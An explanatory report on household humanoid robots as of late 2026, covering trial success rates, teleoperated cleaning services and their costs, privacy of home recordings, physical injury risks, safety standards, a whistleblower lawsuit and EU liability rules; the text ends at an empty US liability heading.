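Figure's trial does less to change the rating for bedrooms. It was the first large counted trial of bed-making by a legged humanoid in unfamiliar homes, but a 67% success rate is hardly high enough for a pilot. Rivière and Denain also require the robot to put loose clothes, books and toys where they belong, but Figure's robot had one basket for everything. Neither Figure nor Sunday counted any attempts at the other four chores.

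The reasons given for the kitchen rating show that a robot can give an impressive demonstration of a chore and still be far from able to finish it. Figure's robot had loaded and unloaded a dishwasher, added detergent and started it, at about 60% of a person's speed. But it handled only glasses, bowls and plates, not forks and knives, and no one had tested it with dried-on food or a nearly full machine.

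### More recordings, or better touch

Figure expects to close the gap with more recordings. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, describes the company's plan to spend a billion dollars in a year paying people to film themselves doing chores. According to 极客公园, Figure has also committed $3.5 billion to computing power, with the first machines due in the second half of 2027. The evidence for this approach includes the experiment in which prediction error fell steadily each time Figure doubled the recordings.

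The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in a September 2025 essay that such recordings lack the most important information, which is touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip. Brooks pointed to an experiment in which a person picked up and lit a match in a few seconds, then took about four times as long after an anaesthetic numbed the fingertips, even though the person's eyes, muscles and lifelong experience were the same.

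Brooks also argued that neural networks learned to recognise speech and images from enormous collections of data after engineers had spent decades working out how to record sound and pictures in a form that kept what mattered to people. Nobody has done this for touch. Video of someone folding a towel doesn't show how hard the fingers press or when the cloth begins to slip, so he concluded that no amount of it would teach a robot real dexterity.

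Figure's evidence so far does not refute him. Figure had earlier taught a robot to find its way through rooms using only video of people, but walking around a sofa doesn't require a sense of touch in the fingers. The chores in the 30 homes also leave a lot of room for error in grip. A robot can squeeze a pillow ten times too hard without damaging it, but the same mistake would break a wine glass.

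Two other results count against the strongest version of his claim. Physical Intelligence's robot has used a key to unlock a door without sensing force, though Rivière and Denain suspect it had trained on that same lock. Sunday has reached about 99% on folding clothes, which many roboticists long treated as a test of dexterity.

Companies are also adding touch sensors, which suggests they take part of his argument seriously. Figure feeds readings from fingertip sensors into the policy that moves the body. In demonstrations listed by The Decoder, a robot with these hands unscrewed a bottle cap, took a single pill out of a box and pushed 5 ml out of a syringe. Figure has not given success rates for these demonstrations. Phone videos don't record touch, so the policy has to learn what the sensors should register during a good grasp from the much smaller collection of robot recordings.

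Sunday has tried to get round this problem with a glove that costs about $200 to make. Volunteers wear it while they do housework, and its shape and sensors closely match those of Memo's hand, so the recordings contain more than a camera could capture. Memo then practises on the company's test rigs and learns from its own mistakes. If this practice produced most of the 99%, human recordings of any kind may be enough for a robot to usually succeed, but it may have to learn the rest from its own failures.

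Figure has not measured how quickly failures fall as it adds human data, so it is unclear whether recordings alone could cut the failure rate from 44% to 1%. It has real success rates only for none of the human data and all of it, which is not enough to show how the rate changes in between or beyond. If each doubling of the data halved the failures, reaching 1% would take six doublings, or 64 times as much data. If each doubling removed only a quarter of them, it would take 14 doublings, or about 16,000 times as much. A company could conceivably pay for 64 times as much data, but not for 16,000 times as much. According to 腾讯科技, Figure presents Helix 2.5 as first evidence that skills can transfer from people to robots, and does not claim to have solved the general problem.

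Figure could measure how fast failures fall by running all four models from its data experiment in real homes. It could test Brooks's argument by training two otherwise identical policies, with and without the fingertip readings, and having both fold a towel and open a jar. Brooks would expect them to do about equally well with the towel and very differently with the jar.

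## Robots observed in people's homes

In the 30-home trial, Figure chose the chores and scored the results. By December 2026, few people outside the companies had used a home robot as paying customers, choosing the chores themselves and judging whether the work was worth the money. In most of the known cases, a remote operator did at least part of the work.

### Buying a NEO

1X sells NEO for $20,000 with priority delivery in 2026, or for $499 a month, according to a company press release. Mielnik puts the deposit at $200. Fortune (2025) reported that the monthly plan requires a six-month commitment. The monthly payments would take about 40 months to reach the purchase price.

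It is unclear whether any paying customer has received a Neo. Heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported that 1X had started full production at a factory in Hayward, California, and planned to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of the year. Contrary Research's *1X*, a company profile, says that 1X "has started initial consumer deployments", but that may refer to the test programme 1X planned for late 2026 rather than ordinary sales. No news outlet seems to have interviewed an owner yet.

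1X promises that NEO will do a few tasks from the first day, such as opening doors for guests, fetching items and turning off the lights at night, according to The Robot Report. When Joanna Stern tried the robot in 2025, an operator still had to control it to fetch items. 1X has since claimed that a new model lets NEO "generate and execute actions across countless scenarios", but such a broad claim is hard to assess without a count of attempts like Figure's.

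The owner uses an app to list chores that NEO hasn't learned and choose a time for them. A 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset then does the chores through the robot. The Robot Report describes these sessions as a way to get the chore done while the robot learns from it. Fortune's account suggests that remote operation is the normal arrangement for cleaning. If so, a buyer would mostly be getting a remote cleaning service along with a $20,000 robot. A session can't last all day because NEO runs for four hours on a charge (Merritt, 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*).

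### Hiring a humanoid by the hour

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, began sending humanoids to paying customers in late July 2026. It had eight robots, used most of them for development and accepted customers only by invitation, according to KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* (2026). A visit lasted an hour and cost $30, or $60 with two robots. Min (2026) reported in *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* that Tau's robots cleaned more than 50 homes in about a month. By December, customers could book up to three hours, Tau usually sent two robots, and its website listed Los Angeles as well as the Bay Area, according to Maxam's *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (2026).

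One trained operator controls each robot throughout the visit, while software helps balance it and run its motors, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, told CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* that the robot can't work out on its own how to walk upstairs or where to vacuum, and that people direct most of this. In Figure's Helix 02, the two upper networks make such decisions. Tau's software seems closer in function to Helix 02's balance layer.

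Maxam reports that Tau now says operators can leave some tasks to the robot's software and take back control whenever they judge it necessary. The software may have taken on more of the work since the summer, but humanoid.guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid home cleaning at $30 an hour* pointed out that early news coverage gave no figures on autonomy.

Tammie Siew, one of the first customers, told Min that the robot stumbled a little, which Siew found endearing, like watching a child. Siew didn't mind waiting longer and reading a book if it meant not having to clean the toilet. Tau admits that its robots are slower and less capable than a human cleaner. Siew's account is one person's reaction to a first visit from a service that selects its customers, and it doesn't cover how clean the apartment was afterwards.

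Repeat bookings would be better evidence. Tau offers weekly visits, so it must know how many households cancel after a month. It charges by time rather than by chore, so the length of a visit doesn't show how long the robot takes to clean a bathroom.

Ken Goldberg, an engineering professor at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that the robots can do a useful job of cleaning a house. He said that picking objects up off the floor is still hard for robots, and that wiping counters and cleaning underneath things are very difficult. Koch says that vacuuming already works "pretty well" and that wiping a kitchen counter is "pretty doable". An inspector could test these claims by examining 50 kitchens without knowing whether a robot or a person had cleaned each one.

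### Other robots for hire

Another San Francisco start-up, Gatsby, charges a flat $150 per visit. Its founder, Frishberg, says an average cleaning service in the city charges $150 to $300. A visit takes about three hours and covers the dishes, floors, surfaces, bed and laundry, according to KG95's *Who's Ready for a Robot Housekeeper?* (2026).

Reports disagree about how much of this the robot does by itself. PYMNTS says the service has no live human operator, while KG95 and Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150* say remote operators can help with difficult parts. Figure's results are a reason to expect some human help. Figure measured success rates of 62% for towels and 67% for beds in unfamiliar homes, and at those rates a robot would get both right on only about 42% of visits. Gatsby may have a much better system, use a looser standard for a finished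 chore, or have people step in.

In China, X Square Robot reportedly sends robots into homes alongside human cleaners for about $7, according to The Gadgeteer's *Tau's $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026). The cleaner can do whatever the robot can't, so it is hard to know what the robot contributed. AgiBot rents out a humanoid with an operator from about $517 a day. The service received more than 5,500 orders in three months, PYMNTS reports, but the early customers wanted the robots for company parties, shop promotions and live streams.

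Robots that only fold laundry have been used more widely. Sunday's Memo worked in 20 homes. The BBC's *Eggie, Neo, Isaac and Memo are domestic robots* describes seven stationary robots called Isaac, made by Weave Robotics, that fold laundry around San Francisco. An Isaac takes 90 seconds to fold a T-shirt. Neither Memo nor Isaac has to walk, and folding mistakes do little harm.

### Counting the help

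None of these services publishes a complete record of how often people help the robots. Such a record would need more than one number, as this hypothetical one-hour visit shows.

| Chore | Length | Interventions | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum the living room | 25 min | 1 | 4 min |
| Wipe the counters | 10 min | 0 | 0 min |
| Empty the bin | 10 min | 3 | 3 min |
| Pick up clothes | 15 min | 1 | 15 min |
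| Total | 60 min | 5 | 22 min |

The company could truthfully report that the robot needed help five times an hour, that it worked autonomously 63% of the time, or that it did one chore in four without help. The number of interventions is misleading on its own because it ignores how long each one lasts. The operator picked up all the clothes, which counts as one intervention, as would controlling the robot for the whole visit. The share of time a robot works autonomously, such as the 99.8% that Sunday reported for Memo, can be high even when there are many short interventions.

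For each chore, the log should contain the customer's request, the start and finish times, and whether the result met a standard set beforehand. For each intervention, it should record when the person took over, when the robot resumed, who asked for help, and why. It should also distinguish between spoken hints, direct steering, and physical help from someone in the room, such as lifting the robot off a rug. Software can record when control changes hands, but a person has to add most of the reasons.

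The log also has to include chores that the staff refused or the customer gave up on. Otherwise a company could improve its figures by turning down difficult jobs. Tau excludes ladders, outdoor work and anything involving medication or cash. These limits are sensible, but they make its visits easier than doing all of a household's chores.

Even in a complete log, the number of interventions depends on how cautious the operators are. If an operator takes over whenever the robot reaches for a glass, nobody learns whether the robot would have dropped it. The same robot will seem less capable with a nervous operator than with a relaxed one, and a fall in interventions may only mean that the company told its staff to wait longer. Reports should therefore list broken objects and unfinished chores alongside the intervention rate.

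KQED reports on a proposed county permit scheme that would track the introduction of humanoids and help officials assess job losses, fires and other safety issues. The permits could also require companies to report interventions.

### What an operator's hour does to the price

The cost of remote help for one chore is

operator cost = hourly wage × operator minutes ÷ 60

Figure's job advertisement *Humanoid Robot Operator* offers $28 an hour for testing robots and working with them on site. Verne Robotics offers $20 to $30 an hour in San Francisco for operating two-armed robots to collect data. Remote cleaning is a different job, but $28 an hour is a reasonable guess at its wage.

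At that wage, Tau keeps $2 from each hour of service after paying the operator. The robot costs $50,000 to make, according to CBS News. If it worked 3,000 paid hours before wearing out (an invented figure), it would lose about $17 of its value each hour. Each hour of service would then cost Tau about $45 and bring in $30, before payroll taxes, repairs and the minivan that brings the robot. Sending a second robot with its own operator would double the loss.

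1X would face a similar problem with its $499 monthly plan. The fee would pay for less than 18 hours of operator time, or about 36 minutes a day, with nothing left for the robot itself. An hour of operator time every day would cost 1X $840 a month in wages for each household.

A slower robot makes each chore cost more in operator wages. In Stern's test, NEO took five minutes to put three items in the dishwasher. At that pace, loading 30 items would take an operator 50 minutes and cost about $23 in wages.

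Fortune put a human housekeeper's visit at $170 to $220 and calculated that NEO's purchase price is less than the cost of two years of weekly visits at the higher rate. The comparison assumes that the robot can replace the whole visit. Rivière and Denain say that robots usually take at least three times as long as people. At three times as long, a Tau robot would need nine hours for a job that takes a cleaner three hours, and the customer would pay $270.

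Companies can reduce the cost by having one operator help several robots. The share of an operator's time that each robot needs is

share = interventions per hour × minutes per intervention ÷ 60

A robot that needs six interventions an hour, each lasting three minutes, needs an operator 30% of the time. One operator could in principle look after three robots, reducing the wage cost to about $9 per robot-hour. But if the robots need help at random times, two or more will need it at once about 22% of the time, and at least one will have to wait. That is harmless if the robot is holding a towel, but may not be if it is holding a full saucepan. With two robots per operator, the overlap drops to 9% of the time, but the cost rises to $14 per robot-hour.

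Tau also relies on its operators to keep people and robots from getting too close, Koch told CBS News. An operator can't do that properly for three homes at once, even if the robots rarely need help with the cleaning. People controlled Memo for only 0.2% of its working time. At $28 an hour, that would cost about six cents per robot-hour, but only if nobody had to watch the robot the rest of the time.

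Until then, Tau has to hire more operators as it grows. It hopes to do 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027. If each cleaning used two robots for an hour, with one operator per robot, Tau would need 2,000 operator-hours a week, or 50 people working full time.

### What operators see and companies keep

Tau's operators see the home through cameras on the robot's head and both wrists. The robots also record depth, from which a computer can reconstruct the layout of a room. The company has disabled the microphones, so operators can speak to the customer through a loudspeaker but can't hear a reply. According to PYMNTS, operators are background-checked employees who work in Tau's own building.

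More people can see the recordings afterwards. KTVU lists Tau's engineers, contractors who store and process the data, and supervisors and support staff if something goes wrong. The Gadgeteer reports that workers at a labelling company, who mark what the images contain, have view-only access, and that authorised people can watch saved video from outside Tau's building.

Tau keeps the footage indefinitely unless the customer asks it to delete it, and it keeps written records of each visit for seven years. It doesn't blur faces in the training footage, though it promises not to run facial recognition. Customers can't opt out of recording. The terms also give Tau a perpetual, worldwide licence to the footage, which remains in force after the account is closed. If a customer requests deletion after Tau has trained a model on the footage, Tau will stop using the footage but can't remove its influence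 from the model.

Tau's robots stay out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer includes them in the booking, and customers can put other rooms or objects off limits. The operator has to follow these instructions, so the protection depends on the operator remembering them. An adult must be home for the whole visit and can stop it at any time. Visitors, children and flatmates may appear in the recordings without having agreed to any terms.

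1X promises no-go zones for NEO and the ability to blur people's faces. The rings on its ears change colour when an operator is connected, according to Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025). All three measures help, but a robot barred from the bedroom can still film it through an open door, and people in another room can't see the rings. Blurring faces doesn't hide a bank statement on the table. Goldberg raised the same concern about Tau's cameras, which may record bills and receipts.

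Recordings from home robots can spread even when the people in them have signed an agreement, as happened with robot vacuums. In December 2022 and January 2023, MIT Technology Review reported that iRobot, the maker of the Roomba, had collected video in product testers' homes and sent it to contractors outside the United States for labelling. Images from the test robots, including one of a woman on a toilet, reached social media. iRobot said its agreement with the testers covered the data collection, but some testers felt they hadn't signed up for this, according to Reviewed's *Is my robot vac spying on me?*.

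Tau explains its recording much more plainly than that, and the company that labels its images is only permitted to view them. But that company's workers could still photograph their screens. A humanoid cleaning a bathroom at shelf height also records more than a robot vacuum on the floor.

Deleting recordings may not remove them. The security expert Schneier, in *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI*, noted that the vacuum maker Ecovacs reserved the right to keep photos, videos and voice recordings that customers had deleted in its app. Stored footage can also reach outsiders through subpoenas, search warrants or intruders, as McGee, a critic quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, points out.

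### Whether remote help leads to autonomy

The makers argue that robots can't learn to work in homes without this help. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, calls the exchange a "social contract" and says, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better." Tau says the only way it knows to reach autonomy is to learn from real work in real homes. TechRadar's writer agreed that humanoids will need a lot of data from users before they become useful.

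Interventions are particularly valuable for training. Suppose a robot catches a vacuum cleaner's cable on a chair leg, and the operator backs the robot up and frees the cable. The recording contains the situation the policy couldn't handle and a movement that solved it. Ordinary demonstrations, like those for the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, contain few such moments because skilled operators rarely get into trouble.

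The claim that no other way exists is harder to defend. Figure pretrained Helix 2.5 on recordings of people doing chores, and Sunday used gloves that volunteers wore at home. These methods also record inside homes, but they don't require a stranger to steer a robot through a customer's kitchen, and they produce far more data. If Tau's first 50 visits each lasted an hour and used one robot, they produced 50 hours of recordings, an amount Figure's app was collecting every 86 seconds in September.

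Each hour of Tau's recordings is still more useful, because it captures the movements of the robot that has to do the work. Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on only about 400 hours of housework by mobile robots, along with much other data. At 1,000 cleanings a week, Tau would pass 400 hours within days. Its recordings might therefore be most useful for fine-tuning a model that has already learned from people.

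Critics also object to who pays for this. Ali Ansari, who heads the data company Micro1, told MIT Technology Review that robotics companies spend more than $100 million a year on real-world training data. Tau's customers supply such data and also pay for the visit, although the low price may be their compensation. On the cost estimate above, Tau would lose about $15 an hour on the cleaning, a modest price for an hour of recordings from a real home. The recordings are valuable to Tau even if the floor is still dirty at the end, so its interests only partly match the customer's.

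Koch expects to phase out the operators around 2028 or 2029. Goldberg thinks effective home cleaning is another decade away. Monthly intervention rates, reported separately for first and repeat visits, would help show which forecast is more likely. If operators intervened less only in homes the robots clean every week, the robots might just have learned those rooms. If operators also intervened less on first visits, with chores of the same difficulty, the robots would be learning something they could use in new customers' homes.

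## How a home humanoid can injure people or damage property

Tau's operators have to keep customers and robots apart, and an autonomous robot would have to use its own software to keep away from people. It could hurt someone by falling on them, hitting them, trapping a finger, dropping something, spilling boiling water or catching fire. Falls are especially hard to deal with because cutting power to the motors, the usual way to make a robot safe, can make a humanoid fall.

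### Why cutting the power can make things worse

Engineers normally make a factory arm safe by cutting the power to its motors. Bolts hold the arm to the floor and brakes clamp its joints, so it stops and stays where it is. But a two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright, so if someone presses the emergency stop, its knees may fold or its whole body may topple. A flat battery or a crashed computer can have the same effect. Even if brakes locked its joints, a robot in the middle of a step would fall because its weight is ahead of its supporting foot.

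It is safer to bring the robot to rest before cutting the power. Tangermann reported in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026) that Agility's latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Kneeling widens the robot's base and lowers its body, so it has less far to fall. But the robot needs working motors and balance software to kneel, and those may be what has failed. The method also suits a warehouse better than a kitchen, where someone is nearly always close by and the robot would be kneeling most of the time.

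### The energy of a fall

The energy that a fall can release is

E = m × g × h

where *m* is the robot's mass, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and *h* is the height of its centre of mass. For a 30 kg robot with its centre of mass at 0.9 m, this gives 30 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 265 joules. At 60 kg it is 530 joules. 1X's NEO weighs about 30 kg and Figure 03 about twice as much. The true figures are slightly lower, because the centre of mass of a robot lying on the floor is still perhaps 10 cm above it.

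If the robot topples stiffly, like a plank of length *L*, its head reaches the floor at a speed of

v = √(3 × g × L)

If a robot 1.8 m tall topples stiffly, like a pole, its head hits the floor at about 7.3 metres per second, or 26 km/h, whatever the robot weighs. Starting from a lean of five degrees, the fall takes about 1.3 seconds. An adult facing the robot might step aside in that time, but a baby on a rug could not.

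The severity of the injury also depends on how much of the energy goes into the person, which part of the body the robot hits and how quickly it stops. The average force is the absorbed energy divided by the stopping distance. Suppose a quarter of the 265 joules goes into the person underneath and the rest into the floor and the robot. The average force is about 6,600 newtons if a hard edge stops within 1 cm, but about 1,300 newtons if padding and flesh give way by 5 cm.

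The heavier robot falls with about as much energy as a 60 kg adult who trips. People often get only bruises when someone falls on them, but a person usually bends, puts out their hands and has no metal edges. For a frail person, being knocked over may be more dangerous than the robot's weight, because hitting the floor can break a hip.

### Does a bigger robot have to be more dangerous?

Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot. Springy tendons in human legs store energy and return it at the next step. According to Brooks, current humanoids are stiff and balance by using powerful motors to pump energy into their legs. If the robot regains its balance, the legs push that energy into the ground over the next few hundred milliseconds. If it falls, its legs may swing freely and hit whatever is in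 the way.

A reader suggested cutting the motors as soon as the robot detects a fall. Brooks replied that the limbs would already be moving fast by then, "like an axe falling on you". Cutting the motors stops them from adding energy but does not remove the energy the limbs already have.

Brooks points out that a robot enlarged by a factor of *s* in every direction has *s*³ times the mass. A robot scaled up to twice the height therefore needs 2³ = 8 times the energy to move its limbs at the same speed. Brooks adds that the real increase could be greater, because a leg's strength grows only with its cross-section, so a bigger robot needs proportionally thicker legs. A fall releases 2⁴ = 16 times the energy, because the centre of mass is also twice as high.

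A taller robot is not always heavier, however. Unitree's G1 is about 1.3 m tall and weighs about 35 kg. A G1 scaled up to NEO's height of about 1.68 m would weigh over 70 kg, but NEO weighs less than the actual G1. If the G1's centre of mass is at 0.7 m (an assumption), its fall would release about 240 joules, nearly as much as NEO's, so people who feel safe right beside a child-sized humanoid may be too relaxed. Brooks is right that size makes safety harder, but a designer can offset much of the effect by saving weight.

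Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots, which compete with legged ones. He was once too close to an Agility robot when it fell, and says he hasn't dared to go near a walking one since. In the comments on his essay, someone who appears to work for Agility described a 24-month plan for a robot that could safely leave its enclosure in an industrial setting, and called that timeline conservative. Brooks replied that any future timeline can seem conservative and turn out not to be.

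### Light limbs and soft covers

Makers try to reduce the harm from a collision by making the robot lighter, covering it in soft material and changing how its motors drive the joints. Figure put foam over the places where Figure 03 could pinch someone and covered much of the robot in fabric. 1X moves NEO's joints with tendons, which let the motors work with less gearing.

Gearing matters because a spinning motor resists a sudden stop, and the gears multiply that resistance by the square of the gear ratio. At the hand, it feels like an additional mass:

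added mass = (gear ratio)² × rotor inertia ÷ (distance from joint to hand)²

In an invented example, a motor has a rotor inertia of 0.00005 kg·m² and moves a hand 0.3 m from the joint. With a gear ratio of 100, the motor adds about 5.6 kg to the hand's effective mass, compared with about 56 grams at a ratio of 10. The arm with the lower ratio would therefore hit much more gently at the same speed, and someone could push it away more easily.

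Limiting a robot's force to prevent injuries also limits the work it can do. A robot needs about 196 newtons to lift a 20 kg bag of pet food, which is more than enough to hurt a trapped finger. The software could allow high forces only during lifting, but it would then have to reliably detect whether the robot is gripping a bag or an arm. Soft covers don't limit what the robot can lift, but they get dirty in a kitchen and do little to protect someone from the weight of a robot that has fallen on them.

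### Trapped fingers, kettles and knives

A robot's elbow can trap a finger even when it closes slowly. The harm depends on pressure, which is force divided by area, so a force of 100 newtons that a palm can easily bear may injure a fingertip caught against a thin edge. A robot that stops when it detects resistance can still keep the finger trapped, so it also has to open the joint.

Holding a glass requires a grip between two limits. If two fingers press on opposite sides, each must press with at least

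N = m × g ÷ (2 × μ)

where μ (mu) is the friction between finger and glass. A full glass weighing 0.4 kg needs about 2.5 newtons per finger when μ is 0.8, and about 4.9 newtons when water halves the friction. A robot that always uses the dry setting will drop wet glasses, and one that always squeezes hard may crush a thin one. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes NEO's hands as having touch sensing and force control, which are the right tools for this problem, but adds that the hardware still needs reliable autonomy.

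A robot that moves gently can still cut someone with a knife. If it presses the blade against skin with 10 newtons, about the weight of a one-litre bottle of water, and the edge touches one square millimetre, the pressure is about 100 times atmospheric pressure. A robot can also scald someone without touching them, for example by pouring tea into their lap. Water at 60 °C can cause a serious burn in about five seconds, and tea straight from the kettle is much hotter. Sensible precautions are to have the robot carry knives with the blade covered and keep hot pans away from people, or to bar it from handling either. Whether the robot can recognise a dangerous request is a separate problem.

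A 2 kWh battery (an illustrative size) stores 7.2 million joules, about 27,000 times the energy of the 265-joule fall. That energy is harmless unless cells overheat. In a lithium-ion battery, a cell damaged by a fall or a charging fault, for example, can overheat and heat its neighbours until they fail too, giving off flammable gas. Metal foundries seem to take the risk seriously. When Figure wanted to melt down its old robots, no foundry it contacted in the United States or Mexico would accept robots with lithium-ion batteries, according to Figure AI's *F.02 Decommission* (2026).

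In August 2026 a Chinese robot training for a competition ran into a wall, fell on its back and gave off a shower of sparks, as Landymore reported in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (2026). Sparks like these could start a fire on a carpet, whether or not the battery burned.

### Safety standards

The most detailed limits on contact between people and robots were written for factories. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial arms that work beside people, divides the body into 29 parts and sets limits at the onset of pain, according to the German research institute Fraunhofer IFF (2019). According to *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), the permitted strain can be either the pain threshold or the onset of slight injury, such as swelling or a small bruise, depending on the risk.

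For the chest, the specification allows a steady force of 140 newtons and twice that in a brief blow. It treats the chest as a spring with a stiffness *k* of 25,000 newtons per metre, so the most energy that a blow may deliver is

E = F² ÷ (2 × k) = 280² ÷ 50,000 ≈ 1.6 joules

An arm with an effective mass of 4 kg reaches this limit at about 0.9 metres per second, roughly the speed of a person reaching for a cup. The 30 kg robot's fall releases about 170 times as much energy. Even if only a tenth of that energy reached someone's chest, the impact would be about 17 times the limit. It might still not cause serious injury, because the limit marks the start of pain rather than the point at which ribs break.

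These limits were hard to establish. Fraunhofer IFF found only a few impact studies on human volunteers, and some of those gave limits whose meaning was unclear. Researchers later tested 112 volunteers at 28 places on the body, slowly increasing the force until it was slightly painful. The limits are meant for adult workers, but a home may also have children. A robot's hanging hand is level with an adult's thigh, where the specification allows fairly forceful contact, but also with a two-year-old's face, where it allows no blows. According to the website Humanoid Liability, ISO has since incorporated the specification into ISO 10218-2:2025, its main standard for industrial robot systems.

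ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition covers personal care robots, is closer to the needs of a household. According to BSI, the British standards body, that edition paid too little attention to the hazards of particular types of robot because there was little experience of service robots in real use at the time. The revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers personal and commercial use and considers the conditions for physical contact with people. It had reached final approval by June 2026. ISO's summary of the revision doesn't mention legs or balance, so it gives buyers no assurance that a robot meeting the standard will stay upright.

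A separate draft, ISO 25785-1, does address balance. When proposing it, ISO noted that the existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks did not cover machines that must actively balance. Novanta, a company that takes part in the work, says in its post *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the work began in July 2025. In June 2026 the standard was a committee draft, an early stage at which national bodies comment on the text. Humanoid Liability expects publication in 2027.

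ISO's draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* applies only in workplaces that restrict public access. It excludes household robots and cites ISO 13482 as an example of a standard for them. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, so Tau's cleaning robots might fall outside it on both grounds. The draft's rules on balance therefore don't cover robots in homes, and ISO 13482 was written before anyone sold legged humanoids for housework. Another ISO draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, is meant to contain rules common to industrial and service robots, but it is still at an early stage.

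Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies published from 2021 to 2025. Most dealt with physical safety, including collision avoidance, flexible joints and ways of coping with falls. Fewer dealt with standards, which Sárosi found lagged behind the technology.

### The lawsuit against Figure

The most detailed public claims about how much force a humanoid intended for homes can exert come from a lawsuit. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure dismissed a safety engineer for raising concerns about its robots. No court has established that the allegations are true.

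Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post about the complaint, lists its main allegations. In impact tests, the Figure 02 allegedly produced forces more than 20 times the human pain threshold and more than enough to fracture an adult's skull. A malfunctioning robot allegedly punched a steel refrigerator, leaving a gash 0.64 cm deep and narrowly missing an employee. Another allegedly came within two feet of kicking someone in the head. Gruendel also claims that Figure dropped the certification of an emergency stop and removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

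The claim about the skull is physically plausible. ISO/TS 15066 allows a steady force of 130 newtons on the forehead. Twenty times that is 2,600 newtons, which is in the range where the thinner bone at the side of the skull can break. But the pain threshold varies across the body, so the multiple is hard to interpret without knowing which threshold the testers used. Its meaning also depends on whether they ran the arm at full speed, as a worst-case test should, or at the speed the robot would use around people.

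Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and that the allegations were "falsehoods" it would discredit in court. Gruendel says that the company cited a change in business direction at the time, and that a review about five weeks earlier had been positive. These claims may help decide why Figure dismissed Gruendel, but they provide little evidence of how hard the robot could hit. A court could rule on whether the dismissal was lawful without deciding whether the robot was safe.

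News outlets do not seem to have reported a judgment or settlement. Modern Robotics & A.I. still listed the lawsuit among the controversies around Figure's chief executive in December 2026. Figure had retired the Figure 02 that September, so the alleged forces may not apply to the Figure 03. The company could show buyers whether they do by publishing impact tests of the current model, with the speed and body part for each test.

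### Recorded accidents

The best-documented recent case of a humanoid putting a child at risk of injury happened at a public demonstration in June 2026. The robot kicked a small child in the stomach, and engineers said that it had functioned "as intended" (Prada, *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, 2026). Kowal (2026), in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu*, says the kick happened during a martial arts show in China and describes it as an accident that ended well. The keywords on Herda's *Robot kopol malé dieťa do brucha, incident vyvolal veľké obavy* (2026), which asks who was to blame, suggest that the robot was a Unitree G1.

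If the engineers were right, the robot was working properly and made the kick it was supposed to make while a child was standing within reach. Better motors or a more accurate kick would not have prevented this, but a barrier or software that stopped the robot when people were close might have. A household robot doesn't need to perform martial arts, but it may throw out a leg just as suddenly to keep its balance.

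No public body seems to publish a count of injuries from home humanoids. A tally of news stories could include one accident several times and miss many others, because a filmed kick gets reported in several countries while a pinched finger in a private kitchen probably goes unreported. Even a complete count would have to be divided by the hours the robots had worked, or a popular robot could look more dangerous than a rare one.

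With few robots in homes, a record free of injuries would also be weak evidence of safety. Fifty one-hour visits without an injury would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence, with an injury rate as high as about 6% per visit. To show that injuries happen less than once in 10,000 hours, companies would need about 30,000 hours without one. Twenty robots working four hours a day would take about a year to log that many. At four hours a day, one injury in 10,000 hours would still mean roughly one every seven years in each home.

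### Who pays in Europe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier for injured people to claim against a manufacturer. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A robot sold before then stays under the 1985 rules, even if it injures someone in 2028. Under both sets of rules, the injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

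The new directive expressly treats software as a product. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect caused by an update under its control, or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety. This matters for home robots because an update may change how they behave. The directive covers damage to private property as well as injury, and drops the old €500 threshold, so an owner could claim for a scratched refrigerator. It doesn't cover damage to the defective robot itself.

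Someone scalded by a robot would find it hard to prove why its neural network caused it to drop the kettle. The directive therefore allows courts to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and to presume a defect if it does not. Courts must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. A robot falling over while folding towels would probably count as such a malfunction. The manufacturer can contest the presumption, and in many countries it can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

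The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks before they sell it, including those from contact with people in a shared space. An outside body must check certain machines whose safety functions rely on self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. A robot whose network stays fixed after training might not count as self-evolving. The regulation also excludes many electrical household appliances, and manufacturers and regulators may disagree about whether a housework humanoid counts as an excluded appliance. If it does, other EU product safety rules would apply.

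### Who pays in the United States

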